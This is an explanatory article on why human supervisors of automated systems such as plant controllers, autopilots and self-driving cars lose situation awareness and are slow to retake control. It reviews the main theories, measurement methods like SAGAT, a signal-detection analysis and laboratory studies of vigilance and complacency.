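# The out-of-the-loop problem: why supervisors of automated systems lose track and how long they take to re-engage

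## What being out of the loop means

The out-of-the-loop performance problem is that people who have been supervising an automated system show worse detection, understanding or control than people who have been doing the same task themselves. Researchers have studied it in aircraft cockpits, power-plant control rooms and cars that steer and brake on their own. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, report finding the phrase in a 1972 US patent for the computer control of aircraft. They credit Mica Endsley, Esin Kiris and David Kaber with first formalising the idea in the 1990s.

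An invented case shows what the terms refer to. An operator works the night shift at a water treatment plant, where a controller keeps a tank 60 percent full by opening and closing an inlet valve. The controller has not failed in eight months. At 3:10 the level sensor sticks. Demand for water is dropping, so less leaves the tank than enters it, but the controller still receives a reading of 60 percent and leaves the valve open. At 3:22 a separate float switch near the brim sets off an alarm. The operator, who has been filling in the shift log, looks up, sees 60 percent on the screen, takes the alarm to be false and silences it. At 3:25 the operator has some doubts and partly closes the valve. At 3:27, after comparing the flow meters, the operator works out that the sensor has stuck. If nobody had touched the valve, the tank would have overflowed at 3:30. The operator now runs the valve by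 hand using a backup gauge, lets the level fall too far, corrects it, and has it steady at 3:50.

### Acting and monitoring

The operator's job is supervisory control, which means instructing the machine that carries out the task, watching it and stepping in when needed. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who contrasted it with direct teleoperation, in which a person controls a remote machine's movements. In Sheridan's diagram, a sensor, a controller and an actuator (the part that moves something, such as a valve) form a loop with no person in it. A longer circuit connects this loop to a human who can monitor, operate or reprogram the machine.

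That drawing shows two jobs, and a designer can automate either without the other. One is acting on the process, which at the plant means moving the valve. The other is monitoring, or following what the water and the controller are doing. Wilson and colleagues call these the control loop and the information loop, and they read Endsley and Kiris as concerned mainly with the information loop. The plant's designers automated the acting and left the monitoring to a person. By 3:10 the person had largely stopped monitoring, for reasons that theories of attention try to explain.

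Merat and colleagues built their definitions on the same two jobs. They wrote for a working group of researchers and carmakers from Europe, North America and Japan, whose members discovered early on that they did not agree among themselves about what "the loop" was. Their answer runs as follows:

- **In the loop:** the driver is in physical control of the vehicle and is monitoring the driving situation.
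- **On the loop:** the driver is not in physical control but is monitoring the situation.
- **Out of the loop:** the driver is not monitoring the situation, whether or not the driver is in physical control.

A driver who steers by hand while lost in thought is therefore out of the loop, even with no automation involved. Monitoring requires understanding how the situation will develop, not just looking at the road. It doesn't have to take conscious effort, and an experienced driver in familiar traffic may do it more or less automatically. Merat and colleagues treat the three states as regions of a continuum. For instance, a car that steers itself but pushes back through the wheel keeps the driver partly in the loop.

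Physical control is easy to record from hands, feet, steering and braking. Monitoring is harder to measure, and most studies rely on where the driver looks. Merat and colleagues also allow researchers to assume that drivers are out of the loop if they respond to an impending collision later or less efficiently than they would in manual driving. This inference is weak on its own because late braking, the supposed effect of being out of the loop, can have other causes, so they ask for a measure of monitoring as well.

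Others use "on the loop" differently. According to Wilson and colleagues, it usually means that a human could intervene but is not required to. The National Academies' *Situation Awareness in Human-AI Teams* (2022), a chapter by a US scientific advisory body, applies it to operations so fast or data-heavy that nobody expects a person to catch an error before it happens. The person can only switch the automation off or change its behaviour afterwards. Both usages describe an assigned role, whereas the definition by Merat and colleagues describes what the person is actually doing, which is the only one of the two that an experiment can measure.

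Wilson and colleagues would rather drop the loop metaphor for AI systems that make or recommend decisions. In Sheridan's robots, information flows in from the sensors and instructions flow back to the actuators, which forms a loop. A decision system draws on many sources and does not routinely send its result back to them. Saying that such a system has a "human in the loop" does not specify what the human can see, when they can intervene or whether intervening changes anything.

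### Situation awareness and its measurement

Monitoring well produces situation awareness. Endsley's definition, which the National Academies adopt, has three levels: perceiving what is present, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen in the near future. At the plant, perception is seeing that the inflow meter reads higher than the outflow meter while the level reading stays flat. Comprehension is realising that those readings cannot all be right, so the tank must be filling and the level sensor must be wrong. Projection is working out that the water will reach the brim at about 3:30. A person can read every dial correctly and still not comprehend the situation. Comprehending it without perceiving the readings is harder, because comprehension and projection build on perception. For this reason, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) argue in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering,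 and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* that a failure to perceive affects both later levels.

Endsley also devised the best-known way to measure it, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The experimenter freezes a simulation at a random moment, blanks the displays and asks the operator questions at all three levels, such as how full the tank is, whether the controller is working properly and how full the tank will be in ten minutes. The answers are then scored against the true state of the simulation. In Garland and Endsley (1995), *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness*, Endsley explains how to keep operators from preparing for the test. The questions should cover everything the operator needs to know, each freeze should use a random selection of them, and no freeze should come in the first three to five minutes.

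One objection is that the freezes interrupt the task and may change how people do it. Endsley tested this with six experienced former military fighter pilots, who flew 90 simulated combat missions. In a third of the missions, the pilots knew there would be no freeze. In the rest, they expected a possible freeze, and half of those missions had one, lasting two minutes. The numbers of enemy aircraft shot down (p = .861) and own aircraft lost (p = .223) did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Endsley took this as evidence that neither a freeze nor the threat of one affects performance. With six pilots, though, the study could have missed a modest effect, and the pilots did lose slightly more aircraft when they expected a freeze that never came.

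*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 systematic reviews and found that they disagree on whether SAGAT is intrusive. One review counted 11 studies that tested whether SAGAT harmed performance or workload, and none found that it did. The main alternative is the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), in which people answer questions while the task continues and the displays stay visible. In the same review, 6 of 15 studies found that SPAM harmed performance or workload.

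The other objection is that, with the screens blank, operators can report only what they remember, and a competent operator may not memorise a number they can look up at a glance. Endsley replies that people can answer questions for five or six minutes into a freeze without noticeable memory decay. Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, pooled 243 studies and judged SAGAT neither overly reliant on memory nor intrusive. Moens and colleagues likewise report no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory. The test therefore does not seem to mark down people with poor memories, but these findings are weaker evidence that it is fair to operators who remember little because they know exactly where to look.

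Researchers also disagree about how strongly the scores are related to performance. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, criticised Endsley's meta-analysis, first published online in 2019, for selecting published links between awareness and performance by their statistical significance, which makes the links look stronger than they are. A newer meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), found a moderate association with task performance. A good score therefore does not guarantee a good response, so experiments need to measure both.

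Some researchers doubt the concept of situation awareness itself. Moens and colleagues cite a critic who considers it only a label for a variety of mental processes. At the 1995 conference whose papers Garland and Endsley edited, Charles Billings warned that using it to explain human error is circular. If the only evidence that the operator lost awareness is that the tank nearly overflowed, then "lost awareness" can't explain the near-overflow. SAGAT avoids this circularity by using questions to measure awareness separately from the outcome, but it works only if the task can be paused. Because of this limitation, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) recorded brain signals as a possible substitute in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*. Eye tracking also works outside the simulator, but according to Moens and colleagues it captures only perception.

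### Four different ways to fail

Writers on automation often fail to distinguish four problems that a supervisor can have. The plant operator could have any one of them without the others.

Vigilance decrement is the tendency to miss more rare signals, or respond to them more slowly, as a watch goes on. An operator who would have caught the disagreeing meters in the first ten minutes misses them in the fifth hour. The cause has to do with time spent watching, and the decrement can affect even someone who completely distrusts the machine.

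Complacency is checking automation less often than its actual reliability and the stakes warrant. It can be present from the first minute of a shift, because it comes from what the operator believes about the controller after eight good months. Rarely checking a machine that almost never fails may be sensible, and a missed failure does not prove complacency unless somebody can say how often the operator should have looked. Gouraud and colleagues describe an early experiment that helps to separate complacency from a vigilance decrement. Participants missed more failures of an automated monitor when they also had other tasks to do by hand, but not when watching the automation was their only job. This looks more like a choice about where to direct attention than an inability to sustain it.

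Automation bias is accepting a wrong suggestion from a machine. An operator who silences an alarm because the screen shows 60 percent is awake and looking at the display, but gives that one reading too much weight against the alarm and two flow meters that contradict it.

Loss of manual skill means getting worse at doing the task by hand through lack of practice. It shows up after 3:27, when the operator knows what is wrong but still lets the level fall too far. Paying closer attention would have let the operator start sooner, but it would not have improved their handling of the valve.

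An analyst who reads a pilot's report after an incident can see that the crew missed something, but can seldom tell whether they had tired of watching or had decided that they did not need to watch. Gouraud and colleagues cite an analysis of NASA's database of aviation safety reports, which found a probable vigilance failure in 77 percent of the incidents where over-reliance on automation was suspected.

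### From failure to steady control

Recovery has several steps, and studies differ in which of them they time.

| Step | At the plant | What a study can record |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 3:10, the sensor sticks | The moment the experimenter introduces the fault |
| Alarm | 3:22, the float switch trips | The moment the signal starts |
| Look | 3:22, the operator looks up | Eyes on the road or the relevant display |
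| First action | 3:25, the operator partly closes the valve | First deliberate steering, braking or other control input |
| Understanding | 3:27, the operator identifies the stuck sensor | A correct diagnosis, or correct answers to questions |
| Steady control | 3:50, the level settles | Time until speed, lane position or level stops swinging |

Driving researchers call the signal to resume control a takeover request. Takeover time is the time from that request to the first deliberate control input, which was three minutes at the plant. Silencing the alarm does not count because it does not affect the water. The time budget is the time from the request until the person must be in control, which was eight minutes. The operator did well by these measures, with five minutes to spare, but acted before understanding the fault and did not achieve steady control until 28 minutes after the alarm.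 The order of the steps can also vary. Someone who has been watching closely may understand the failure before any alarm sounds, while someone who is startled may act before looking properly.

Some failures never set off an alarm. Gouraud and colleagues describe the crash of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 in clear weather. The crew were busy with a red light in the cockpit and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending. The plant operator was in the same position for those twelve minutes before 3:22, when the only evidence of trouble was a disagreement between instruments that someone had to be looking for to notice.

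Carmakers build this difference into their products. Merat and colleagues distinguish systems that the driver must supervise, catching any errors unaided, from systems that only require the driver to respond to a takeover request. Designers of the second kind take the driver out of the loop on purpose, and a camera in the cabin need only confirm that the driver is awake and able to notice the request. Merat and colleagues caution that the driver may still have to stay on the loop if the system does not behave in practice as its designers specified.

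The difference also changes what a response time means. When there is no request to take over, researchers measure from the critical event, so the takeover time includes however long the person took to notice. The plant operator touched the valve three minutes after the alarm, which was fifteen minutes after the failure.

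## Theories of why attention and understanding fade

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating an industrial process can worsen the problems of its human operator instead of removing them. Most later theories develop some part of that argument. They differ mainly on whether people stop checking because they cannot keep it up or because checking so rarely finds a problem.

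### Bainbridge's argument

Designers often automate because they consider operators unreliable. They leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, rather than tasks chosen because people do them well. The operator's job is then usually to monitor the automation and, when it fails, to take over or call someone more experienced. Bainbridge argues that this job prevents people from maintaining the abilities it requires.

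Bainbridge cites Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments to argue that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Adding an alarm, the usual solution, leaves the same problem for whoever has to notice when the alarm system fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve it either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

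When a computer is used because it decides faster than a person and takes more variables into account, the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is hard to see how it could be good enough to approve them. Bainbridge therefore calls the operator's task impossible. This description fits complex control systems better than simple ones. At the water treatment plant, for example, anyone can test the level reading by comparing two flow meters, though doing so is tedious.

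Taking over requires manual skill. When experienced process operators move a plant to a new setting, they make few adjustments and the output settles smoothly, whereas a novice makes it swing around the target. Timing and sizing these adjustments takes practice, so an expert who has only monitored for some years may handle the plant like a novice. Such an operator also can't easily tell whether a gauge is swinging because of a fault in the plant or because of their own clumsy control. Since people usually take over because something has gone wrong, these out-of-practice operators need more skill than usual.

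Taking over also requires knowing how the process generally behaves and what it is doing now. People learn how it behaves by trying things and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching does not replace that experience. Without use, this knowledge becomes harder to recall. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

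An operator in control of a process has knowledge of its current state that includes predictions and decisions already worked out from the readings, and these take time to build up. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must respond to an alarm immediately has no time for this and has to act on minimal information.

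The less often an automated system fails, the less practice its operators get, so the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training. Simulators help, but nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault or write a procedure for it. Employers therefore train operators to follow instructions, but depend on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a fault.

Bainbridge supported this reasoning with scattered studies and control-room practice, but did not test the argument as a whole. For instance, the custom of arriving early shows what operators thought they needed, but not how much worse they would have done without it. Researchers still build on the paper. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies Bainbridge's idea of an irony, a solution that expands the problem, to the field of human factors itself. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) argues that the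 original warnings still hold for AI, and adds new warnings that people struggle to understand such systems and see their limitations.

### Endsley's three routes to lost awareness

Endsley and Kiris narrowed the question to situation awareness and proposed three ways automation reduces it. A later version in the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) lists problems with monitoring, vigilance and trust; poor feedback from systems whose workings are hard to see; and lower engagement by people when the machine does more of the task.

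In the simplest case, supervisors lose awareness because they don't look, and so miss information that is available to them. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, trace this to complacency and vigilance problems.

It is not clear how often vigilance is to blame. *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload* (Endsley and Rodgers, 1997) describes an analysis of 33 incidents among air traffic controllers, drawn from NASA's safety reports. Failing to monitor was the most common perceptual error. Distraction by other tasks accounted for 53 percent of those failures and high workload for 17.6 percent. Vigilance accounted for only 11.8 percent, much less than the 77 percent found where over-reliance was suspected. The controller percentages imply about 17 failures in all, the reports were voluntary and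 often gave little detail about causes, and controllers at the time were directing traffic themselves more than supervising a machine. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that every failure to notice something is a failure of vigilance.

Supervisors can also look at everything and still understand less of it than someone doing the task. Kaber and Endsley attribute this to the difference between controlling a process, which means planning, choosing a response and carrying it out, and reviewing what a computer has done, which means scanning the displays and agreeing or disagreeing. An operator who moves a valve by hand has to predict how the water level will respond and then finds out whether the prediction was right, while one who watches the controller move the valve can skip the prediction. Slides from NASA on why people fail to cope with automation failures link this to the generation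 effect, the finding that people remember material better when they produce it themselves.

Training may worsen the problem. Idaszak and Hulin (1989) associate passive monitoring with training that teaches operators to match a fixed response to each signal. In their view, operators who monitor passively have trouble moving from routine scanning to detecting, diagnosing and correcting a failure.

Research on how people notice their own mistakes suggests one reason why acting might matter. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2017) describes an early reaction-time experiment in which participants corrected all their own errors without feedback. Scalp electrodes also pick up a dip in voltage that peaks about 80 milliseconds after a wrong response. On one theory, the dip reflects a mismatch between the response a person intended and the command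 the brain sent to the muscles. A supervisor sends no such command when the machine errs, and has to find the error on a display. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a smaller dip also follows correct responses, which the mismatch theory does not explain, and the brain's error-monitoring system also responds to other people's errors. Somon and colleagues say that researchers know little about how that system responds to machine errors.

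Endsley and Rodgers measured awareness in people who could only watch. Twenty working air traffic controllers in Atlanta saw re-creations of 14 real incidents in which aircraft had come closer together than the rules allow, with four controllers watching each incident. Each re-creation covered the ten minutes before the error. Using an adapted version of SAGAT, they froze each re-creation two minutes before the error and again when it occurred, and had the controllers mark the aircraft on a map each time. At the first freeze, only 4 of the 14 incidents had even one controller who named the two aircraft that were about to come too close. At the second, at least one of the four controllers missed the error in 8 incidents.

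Endsley and Rodgers compare these results with a study of trainees who directed simulated traffic themselves. The trainees reported aircraft positions with 86 percent accuracy and altitudes with 73 percent, much better than the experienced controllers who only watched. That fits the passive-processing explanation, but Endsley and Rodgers treat the comparison with caution. The two groups saw different traffic, and the experienced controllers were watching the Atlanta incidents, which the controllers originally in charge had failed to handle. A proper test would have some people control a scenario while others watch the same one.

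Another possible effect of handing over control is a weaker sense of agency, the feeling of causing what happens. In a flight-simulator study by Bruno Berberian and colleagues, this feeling weakened as the researchers automated more of the procedure. In *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021), 60 adults followed a moving target with a joystick while a computer secretly corrected part of their error. Their ratings of control rose with the computer's help and began to fall only when it removed more than 90 percent of the error. The two results may differ because the joystick participants kept moving the joystick throughout. Feeling in control is also a poor guide to understanding, since these participants felt more in control with some hidden help than with none.

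Endsley's remaining explanation is a change in feedback. An operator who moves from the plant floor to a control room no longer hears a labouring pump or feels it vibrate. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it, which Bainbridge calls camouflage. Suppose a pipe at the water treatment plant starts to leak. The controller opens the inlet valve a little further, and the tank's level stays at 60 percent. As the leak grows, the valve keeps opening until it can open no further, and the level suddenly drops. An operator filling the tank by hand would have noticed that it needed more and more water, while one watching only the level sees nothing wrong until it drops. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to report unusual corrections, even though engineers normally admire a system that degrades gracefully.

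Researchers need different evidence to identify complacency, passive processing and poor displays. Eye tracking can show whether an operator looked at the flow meters. If the operator looked but cannot say what the readings meant, passive processing is a better explanation than complacency. If people controlling the system by hand with the same displays also miss the fault, the displays are probably the cause.

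### Why watching gets worse over time

Endsley's scheme includes the vigilance decrement but does not explain it. The oldest of the four main explanations is that monitoring uses up a limited supply of mental resources faster than the watcher can restore it. This predicts that people will find monitoring tiring, that harder monitoring tasks will produce a steeper decline in performance, and that rest will help. Gouraud and colleagues cite several studies in which monitoring was stressful and mentally demanding, as the theory predicts. But the theory does not easily explain mind wandering, which increases the longer a task lasts and is more common in easy tasks than in hard ones. Mind wandering also takes mental effort, so people should have less capacity for it as their resources run out. A defender of the theory can answer that mind wandering takes little effort, but this is difficult to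 test because researchers usually infer the supply of resources from the performance it is meant to explain.

The underload account holds instead that watching gives people too little to do, so they slip into a routine and stop processing what they see. If this were the whole problem, monitoring should feel undemanding, and adding demands should improve detection. The reports of stress and effort count against the first prediction. The early experiment counts against the second, because participants missed more automation failures when they also had manual tasks to do. An underload theorist could reply that the extra work has to be part of the monitoring, because tasks elsewhere on the screen draw the eyes away.

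A third explanation is mind wandering. Estimates of how much time people spend in unrelated thought range from 24 to 60 percent. Gouraud and colleagues describe a simulator experiment by Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler, who asked pilots about their thoughts while they flew an approach. When there was more automation and no need to interact with it, the pilots tended to think about something else instead of using the spare time to plan the rest of the flight.

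During such episodes, alpha waves, a brain rhythm associated with suppressing sensory input, become stronger over the back of the head, where the brain processes vision. A person can therefore look at a gauge and take in little from it. Jonathan Smallwood and colleagues proposed that this shallow processing leaves the person with a poor understanding of the situation, which makes the situation less able to hold their attention, so their understanding gets worse still. This is one of the few theories that connect lapses of attention directly to loss of understanding.

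If wandering thoughts cause the misses, misses should be more common when people report being off task, and reports taken just before a failure should help predict who will catch it. Even a strong correlation would not show what caused the wandering. Complacency might come first, because operators who have decided that the machine needs no checking are free to think about other things. Gouraud and colleagues consider both this possibility and the reverse, that mind wandering makes complacency more likely, and conclude that the existing data do not show which is correct. Mind wandering also does not by itself explain why thoughts stray more in the second hour than in the first.

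David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek proposed the resource-control theory in 2015. In their theory, a person's total supply of mental resources stays the same over a watch, but executive control, the ability to keep those resources on a chosen task, weakens. More of the supply therefore goes to unrelated thoughts as the watch continues. The theory predicts that missed signals and off-task thoughts will rise together, and that people will recover if something makes the task compelling again. It can also account for the strain that watchers report, if keeping attention on the task is itself hard work.

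The theory that control over attention weakens during a watch less easily explains deliberate mind wandering, since a bored operator who chooses to plan dinner has not lost control. It also leaves open why control would weaken. If control tires with use, the theory becomes a narrower version of the depleted-resource theory, and only measuring control separately from attention lapses could distinguish the two. Even so, the increase in mind wandering over a watch fits weakening control better than a shrinking supply of attentional resources.

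### Sparse checking as a reasonable choice

In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that an operator can miss a failure without being complacent. Someone monitoring several sources of information has to divide their time between them, and should rarely check one that almost never shows anything new. Even someone who does this perfectly will miss some failures while looking elsewhere. They therefore wanted researchers to judge operators against an optimal checking strategy.

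The water treatment plant shows what such a standard involves. When the level sensor sticks, the tank overflows 20 minutes later. Comparing the flow meters every 20 minutes would always reveal the fault in time, if we ignore the time needed to act. That takes 72 comparisons a day, or about 17,500 in eight months, to catch one failure. At half a minute each, they take 146 hours. An operator who compares the meters once an hour spends a third of that time but checks within the 20-minute window for only one failure in three. The extra checks are worthwhile only if preventing one overflow is worth more than 146 hours of the operator's attention. Otherwise, hourly checks are sensible even though they miss most failures. A reliable float alarm makes frequent checks even less worthwhile.

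MITRE's *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2021) quotes a common definition of complacency, the one used by NASA's aviation reporting system. It rests on an "unjustified assumption" that the system is in a satisfactory state. After eight months without a fault, that assumption is not obviously unjustified. Employers also often install automation so that operators can do other work, and it would be odd to blame them for doing so. The National Academies describe a multitasking effect, in which automation both allows and encourages people to turn their attention elsewhere.

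Those who still speak of complacency point out that operators look at the underlying data less often when automation is running than when they work by hand, a pattern Gouraud and colleagues report from several studies. This alone does not answer Moray and Inagaki, because the optimal number of looks may fall too. A better reply is that operators of very reliable systems can't learn from experience how often to check. Gouraud and colleagues mention systems that fail once in 10 million hours, whose operators tend to underestimate the chance of an error. Someone working 2,000 hours a year would need 5,000 years to expect a single failure, so an operator's sense that checking is pointless is weak evidence of the true risk. The rate of checking that seems worth the trouble to a pilot also may not be the rate the passengers would want.

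Rational sampling also does not explain some of the evidence. If the failure rate is constant and the operator knows it, the best checking rate is the same in the fifth hour as in the first, yet detection declines. The Atlanta controllers had only to watch the traffic, and still overlooked aircraft that were about to come too close to each other. The theory is most convincing when it explains where busy people direct their attention.

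### What an ideal observer would miss

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, explains why rare failures create a problem even for someone who examines every event. In the theory, each event gives the observer an impression of how abnormal things look. These impressions follow one bell curve for normal events, with an average of 0, and another for failures, with an average of d′, measured in standard deviations. The larger d′ is, the better the observer can tell failures from normal events. When d′ is 2, the curves overlap somewhat, and the observer has to choose a cut-off above which to report a failure.

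The best cut-off depends on how common failures are and what each mistake costs. The theory expresses it through β, which is how many times likelier an impression exactly at the cut-off is to come from a failure than from a normal event, if both were equally common. Where p is the proportion of events that are failures, the optimal value is

β = [(1 − p)/p] × payoff ratio

The payoff ratio is the value of correctly staying silent plus the penalty for a false alarm, divided by the value of a correct detection plus the penalty for a miss. The cut-off is then d′/2 + (ln β)/d′.

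With equal payoffs the ratio is 1. If 10 percent of events are failures, β is 0.9/0.1 = 9, and the cut-off is 1 + 2.20/2 = 2.10. Failures average 2, so slightly fewer than half of them, 46 percent, exceed it. If 0.1 percent of events are failures, β is 999 and the cut-off moves to 4.45, almost two and a half standard deviations above the average failure. The observer then reports only 0.7 percent of failures, although their eyesight and effort have not changed. When a miss is no worse than a false alarm, an observer who never reports anything is right 99.9 percent of the time, which is hard to improve on.

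Misses usually do far more harm than false alarms. If we set the value of correct responses to zero, so that only mistakes count, we get these results.

| Failures among events | Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Optimal β | Failures caught | False alarms per 1,000 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 9 | 46% | 16 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 999 | 0.7% | 0.004 |
| 0.1% | 100 | about 10 | 44% | 16 |
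| 0.1% | 1,000 | about 1 | 84% | 159 |

When a miss counts a thousand times as much as a false alarm, the weighting exactly offsets the rarity of failures, and the ideal observer now catches 84 percent of them. But it also raises 159 false alarms for every thousand events, only one of which is a real failure. Few workplaces would tolerate that, and an operator whose colleagues complain about each false alarm is in effect weighing misses and false alarms differently from the safety manual. Warning systems face the same trade-off, which affects how people respond to them. A low hit rate can therefore be a correct response to badly set incentives, and better incentives still leave many false alarms unless failures become easier to tell from normal events.

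The model simplifies the operator's task in four ways. It assumes that the observer knows p and the costs, which the operator of a very reliable machine does not. It treats each event as a single glance, although a slowly filling tank gives the operator several chances to notice. It covers detecting that something is wrong, but not working out what. It also assumes that the observer looks every time. An operator who would catch 84 percent of the failures they examined, but looks in time for only a third of them, catches 28 percent.

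Finally, the calculation holds d′ constant, but d′ may fall during a long watch. False alarms can help show whether it has. Suppose an observer starts with d′ = 2 and a cut-off of 1, and later in the watch catches 50 percent of failures instead of 84. If the observer has become more reluctant to report anything, as we would expect of someone who has learned that failures are rare, and has moved the cut-off to 2, false alarms fall from 16 percent of normal events to about 2 percent. If the observer has instead become worse at seeing failures, so that d′ has dropped to 1 while the cut-off has stayed at 1, false alarms stay at 16 percent.

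## Laboratory studies of people watching for rare failures

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to study why radar operators missed signals they should have seen. In work published in 1948, he had participants watch a pointer move around a blank dial, one step each second, for two hours. Twelve times in each half-hour, an average of once every 150 steps, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance and the participant had to press a key. These jumps came at irregular intervals.

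Participants caught about 84 percent of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 74 percent in the second, 73 percent in the third and 72 percent in the fourth. Most of the decline came between the first and second half-hours, and the total decline was smaller than Bainbridge's use of the work suggests. A telephone call in the middle of the watch was enough to raise detection again. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that watching depletes mental resources, unless a very short break can restore them.

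Mackworth's participants may have become less willing to report a jump, or less able to see one. Raja Parasuraman reported in 1979 that observers get worse at telling signals from non-signals mainly when events come quickly and each must be compared with a standard held in memory. The clock task met both conditions. In slower tasks, observers mostly become more reluctant to respond.

People are also less likely to detect a signal when it is rare, as signal detection theory predicts. Gouraud and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants had to respond to most items and hold back for a few. Participants correctly held back for a smaller share of those few items when they were rarer.

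Participants in the clock test had no other task and no automation to rely on, though, so the test measures sustained watching well but is a poor model of supervisory control.

### Watching automation while doing other work

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, added a machine that did most of the detecting. Across two experiments, 40 participants worked through a flight simulation on a desktop computer in four half-hour sessions. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, detail what appears to be the first of these experiments, with 24 adults, so the two publications are probably not independent evidence.

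Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred, pumped fuel between tanks to hold the main tanks at a set level, and supervised automation that monitored four meters showing temperatures and pressures. Sixteen times in each ten-minute block, a fault moved one meter's pointer away from its normal position. Usually the automation detected the fault, turned on a red light and fixed the fault within four seconds. When the automation missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to press the right key within ten seconds of the fault's start, after which the fault cleared itself.

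The experimenters varied how reliable the automation was and whether its reliability changed. In the constant condition, it caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for some participants and 9 for the others. In the variable condition, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. The automation therefore missed either two or seven faults in a block, which the participant had to catch.

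In the first block the two conditions did not differ significantly. In all eleven later blocks, people in the variable condition caught more of the faults that the automation had missed. Their detection rate passed 80 percent after the fourth block, while the rate in the constant condition stayed low. Gouraud and colleagues report that people who monitored the meters by hand while doing the other two tasks caught over 70 percent. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, people in the constant condition improved but still did not reach the level of the others.

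Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it and keep that view as long as the device keeps behaving the same way. When automation changes every ten minutes, people don't form a fixed view of it.

Moray and Inagaki would ask how often participants should have looked. Each fault lasted ten seconds, so participants had to check the meters at least 60 times in a block to be sure of catching every one. With the more reliable automation, they would find two faults in those 60 checks. The experimenters had also told participants to focus on the tracking and fuel tasks because the automation would handle the monitoring, though not with complete reliability. Participants could reasonably interpret those instructions as allowing them to look at the meters less often.

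Other results are harder to explain as sensible sampling. People in the constant condition were not significantly better at tracking or fuel management, so any attention they saved by neglecting the meters had no measurable benefit. Within that condition, people whose automation missed seven faults in a block caught about the same share as people whose automation missed two. Anyone matching their checks to the failure rate should have looked more often when the automation missed seven. But this comparison between subgroups is weak because each had only about six people.

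The lapses largely disappeared when people had only the meters to watch, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Similarly, in an earlier experiment with simulated air traffic, people whose only job was monitoring were no worse at catching conflicts that a computer aid had failed to flag than at catching the same conflicts without any aid.

The 1992 report also describes a companion experiment in which 18 people had one of the three tasks automated for ten minutes at a time, while six others had no automation. The software occasionally made errors, such as letting the target drift slowly, and the experimenters later asked participants what they had noticed. Participants reported half of the errors in tracking, 40 percent of those in monitoring and a quarter of those in fuel management. They may have noticed other errors and then forgotten them, since the experimenters deliberately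 did not ask after every block. When participants resumed the task manually, they performed about as well as before and no worse than the people who had never had automation.

In all these designs the automation failed many times an hour. Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to real conditions in 1996 by having it fail only once per session. Among participants who also had other tasks, fewer noticed the failure when it came late in the session than when it came early. This is evidence of a vigilance decrement even when there is only one failure to detect. Such experiments need many participants, because each one provides only a single result, whether they noticed the failure. That is one reason most researchers use failures that are unrealistically common.

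### Where the attention goes

In *Thoughts in Flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) asked pilots what they were thinking about, because a missed fault does not show what the person was attending to instead. They had 18 airline pilots fly an arrival into New York's Kennedy airport in a Boeing 747 simulator. Every two minutes an experimenter asked each pilot whether they were thinking about the task at hand, some other part of the flight, or something unrelated, such as dinner.

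The pilots chose how much to automate. At the higher setting, the flight computer worked out when to start descending and how to meet the assigned altitudes and speeds. At the lower setting, the pilots planned the descent and entered each target, while the computer still steered.

| Situation when asked | Task at hand | Other flight matters | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower automation | 50% | 29% | 21% |
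| Higher automation | 27% | 56% | 18% |
| Missing an altitude or speed target | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Meeting the target | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| Working the controls or flight computer | 47% | 51% | 2% |
| Hands off | 24% | 52% | 25% |

With more automation, pilots thought more about the rest of the flight, as its designers hope, and no more about unrelated things. These figures do not support the summary by Gouraud and colleagues that pilots with more automation daydreamed instead of planning. Pilots tended to have more unrelated thoughts when they had nothing to do and when things were going well. The first link is partly trivial, because a pilot typing an altitude into a computer is bound to be thinking about the flight. The second suggests that pilots turn their attention back to the flight when something goes wrong, but only if they notice it.

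The comparison between settings is also limited because only 24 of the 144 answers came from the lower setting, and the pilots may have picked it when they expected a difficult descent. The computer steered at both settings, so the experiment can't show how much pilots' minds wander when they fly by hand.

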